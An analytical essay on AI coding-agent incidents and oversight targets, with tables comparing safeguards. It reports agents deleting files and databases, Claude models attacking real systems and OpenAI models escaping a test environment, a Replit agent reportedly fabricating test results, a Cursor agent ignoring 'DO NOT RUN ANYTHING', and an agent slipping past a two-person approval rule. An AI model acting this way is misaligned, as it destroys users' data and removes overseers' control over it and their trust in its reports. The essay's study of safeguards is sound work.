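The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said such deletions were extremely rare but should never happen. The company was in effect applying both an average pass rate and a limit on severe outcomes. A handful of deletions would not visibly change the pass rate of a widely used product, but OpenAI still added safeguards and steered users towards safer permission settings.

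Some files that agents delete can't be recovered. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's drive while trying to clear a cache, and that recovery software couldn't restore any of the photos or videos.

### Two headlines that don't settle much

In September 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged. It is unclear what permissions the agent had, whether its actions were reviewed, or what state the backups were in, so the case can't show which safeguard was missing.

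*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige* and found that human error had caused it and no AI was involved. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, had reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server deleted the edit. Other reports repeated the claim, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the series has to be edited again and won't air until 2027.

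TV4 is not a neutral party, but its investigation and its named programme director are stronger evidence than anonymous sources. The correction was also slow to replace the original story. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the claim as disputed on October 14. The next day, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) repeated it as fact under a subheading that gave TV4's denial.

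| Case | Access | Review before the deletion | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Could change live data | Instructions only | Rollback worked |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token | None confirmed | Data back in about three days |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Direct access to live database | None | Most content restored or rebuilt |
| GPT-5.6 users, July 2026 | Usually full access, no sandbox | Usually none | Varied |
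| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Television edit, October 2026 | No agent involved, according to TV4 | Not applicable | Footage survived, edit lost |

### When every safeguard depends on one setting

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' live systems during security tests. One had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). In an assessment of four such incidents that September, Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

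Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards underestimates the risk in cases like this. Suppose a test environment is wrongly connected to a real system once in 1,000 tests. Suppose also that one time in ten the model would go ahead with an attack on a system it had identified as real, and that one time in ten a reviewer who knew the system was real would miss the attack. If the three failures were independent, a real attack would get through once in 100,000 tests. But the model and the reviewer may both rely on the same assurance that nothing is real. In that case neither has a reason to stop the attack, and a real attack could get through as often as once in 1,000 tests.

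Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so a more cautious model might have provided some independent protection. A separate check of the network connection would have been more dependable, because it wouldn't have relied on anyone's beliefs about the test. Correct settings aren't always enough, though. TechTarget describes another case in which OpenAI's models left their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

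### What collections of incidents leave out

Several organizations collect reports like these, but their totals are hard to interpret because the number of entries isn't the number of losses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which covers the July database loss, lists three reports: the developer's Reddit post and pages from two small websites. One page dates the loss to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on July 30. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines several users' losses in one entry with an AI-generated summary.

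The largest collection of cases is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera. Cyera says its researchers examined more than 7,200 public reports dating back to September 2023 and verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. It highlights 188 in which agents caused harm without an attacker. NHI Mgmt Group lists 137 incidents of real-world damage and 59 involving poor access controls or bypassed safeguards. Those add up to 196, so the categories must overlap or include cases from outside the 188.

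Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting one of the company's products for preventing this kind of damage. This gives Cyera a reason to count generously, though it doesn't make the cases false. Adversa AI, another security company, looked only at coding agents that destroyed data and counted nine public cases in fourteen months.

Public reports are also a skewed sample. A deleted database is easy to notice and makes a good story, while a wrong entry in a customer's record may never be noticed. Losses get more attention when the agent apologizes or the person affected has a large following. Above all, commands that a reviewer or a sandbox stopped rarely make the news, so these collections can't show how often such safeguards work.

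There is also no count of harmless actions to compare with the incidents. Cyera's 188 cases would be a rate of about one in five million if they came from a billion agent actions, and about one in five billion if they came from a trillion. A rising total could mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that more people are reporting what goes wrong.

The same gap makes it hard to learn which safeguards matter. Adversa AI estimates that users had turned off the safeguards in perhaps half of its nine cases. If a quarter of all agent sessions ran without safeguards, as a quarter of Claude Code sessions run without permission prompts, those sessions would be three times as risky as the rest. If half of all sessions did, they would be no riskier. Users may also turn safeguards off for riskier jobs, or only for trivial ones, and either habit would skew the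 comparison.

The way a failure happened can be better evidence than its frequency. A sandbox that confines an agent to its project folder would have prevented the HOME deletions, regardless of what share of GPT-5.6 users had switched it off.

### Which target would have helped?

An overseer would have checked or prevented different things under each of the four targets. The table leaves out the deleted files from September, because too little is known about them, and the television series, because no agent appears to have been involved.

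| Case | Average pass rate | Cost weighting | Tail limit | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Only if earlier errors had ended the trial | Would check changes to live data | Would require a tested rollback | Would deny access to live data |
| PocketOS | No | Only if someone knew what the token could do | Would require a separate backup | Would limit the token or delay deletion |
| Personal website | No | Only if someone understood the command | Would require a full backup | Would deny access to live data |
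| GPT-5.6 | No | Would favour a cheap sandbox | Would cap deletions across all users | Would keep the sandbox on |

A pass rate target would have helped least, because a lost database counts as only one failed task. The Replit incident may be an exception. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly also made up test results and data. If it started doing this before it deleted the database, a minimum pass rate might have led Lemkin to stop the trial in time.

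Cost weighting works much better in theory, but it depends on the overseer understanding what an action can do. With a whole database at stake, even a small chance of error justifies a quick review, so an agent's decision to delete a storage volume that nobody had asked it to delete would easily qualify. Crane, however, believed the token could only manage domains, and so would have put the possible loss from leaving it on the machine close to zero. Anyone who took "migrate diff" for a simple comparison would have made the same kind of mistake.

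A limit on severe outcomes can also justify different precautions for a user and for the company that makes the agent. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files once in a million sessions, and the files are worth $20,000. The expected loss is two cents a session, so it isn't worth the user's time to approve commands one by one. Across ten million sessions, though, the company should expect ten such deletions. A limit on total deletions would give the company a reason to make the sandbox harder to switch off, even though each user's risk is tiny.

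No small company could have calculated the chance of an agent wiping its database, but a limit on severe losses could still have helped PocketOS. Applying one means asking what would be left if the volume disappeared, and somebody could have answered that in advance. According to Crane, Railway had documented that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Anyone who followed that up would have seen the need for a copy elsewhere, without estimating the agent's error rate.

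The company would have had to define the loss carefully. The PocketOS incident would have breached a limit on hours without access to bookings, but not a limit that covered only the permanent loss of the database, because all the data was recovered.

Fixed rules would have stopped the most deletions, and the vendors mostly chose this kind of remedy afterwards. Replit separated its databases, Railway extended a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and Prisma released a version with no shadow database. But rules benefit from hindsight more than any other target does, because after a deletion an engineer can always write a rule that would have blocked it. A fairer test is whether anyone could have seen the danger beforehand.

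The PocketOS incident passes that test. Railway's dashboard already had the 48-hour delay. Railway's *Postgress volume lost* records that, before the company extended the delay to the API, one of its employees had told another customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Prisma's documentation also warned users not to enter the same address for the real database and the shadow database. By contrast, hardly anyone would have thought to put the HOME mistake on a list of forbidden actions, but a sandbox protects against it anyway.

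Fixed rules fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands anyway. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in enforcing the limits of its planning mode. In one of Adversa AI's cases, a company required two people to approve changes, but an agent that had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions got past the requirement because it didn't apply to the account the agent was using.

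Incident reports also leave out the work that the rules would have blocked or added. The owner of the personal website wanted the agent to fix content on the live site. Read-only access would have saved the database, but it would also have prevented the agent from making those fixes. The agent could have worked on a test copy instead, if the owner had been willing to set one up and check the changes before moving them to the live site.
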